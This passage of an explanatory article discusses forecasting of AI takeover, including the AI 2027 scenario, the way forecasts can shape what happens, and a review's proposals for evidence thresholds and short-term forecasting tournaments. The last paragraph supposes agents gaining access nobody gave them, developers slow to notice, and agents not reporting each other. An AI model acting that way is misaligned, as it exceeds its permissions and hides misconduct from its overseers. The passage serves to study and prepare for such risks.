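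Nobody has a track record of predicting how AI might take power, because it hasn't happened. Skill at forecasting next year's benchmark scores may not help much with unprecedented events. Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them, look for errors in the code or write competing ones. The critique of *AI 2027* shows how useful such outside work can be, but a volunteer wrote it after the scenario had become famous.

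Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies planned around it because they feared falling behind, which helped to keep it true. A takeover scenario might persuade governments that they are in a race and must go faster, or it might frighten them into preventing a takeover. If *AI 2027* doesn't come true, its effect on readers may be part of the reason.

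The review recommends using forecasts to organise preparation, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also suggests deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. For example, if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners who had assumed slow progress should reconsider. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August 2026 is about half that threshold, though work that Claude "leads" under supervision is not quite the same as automated work.

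Finally, the review proposes forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years, to show whose judgement to trust. Most existing questions of this kind are about capabilities. Takeover scenarios would be easier to test if forecasters also predicted how often agents would gain access that nobody gave them, how long developers would take to notice, and whether any agent would report the others. AI companies would have to publish their incidents, because otherwise a year with no reported incidents might only mean that nobody had looked.
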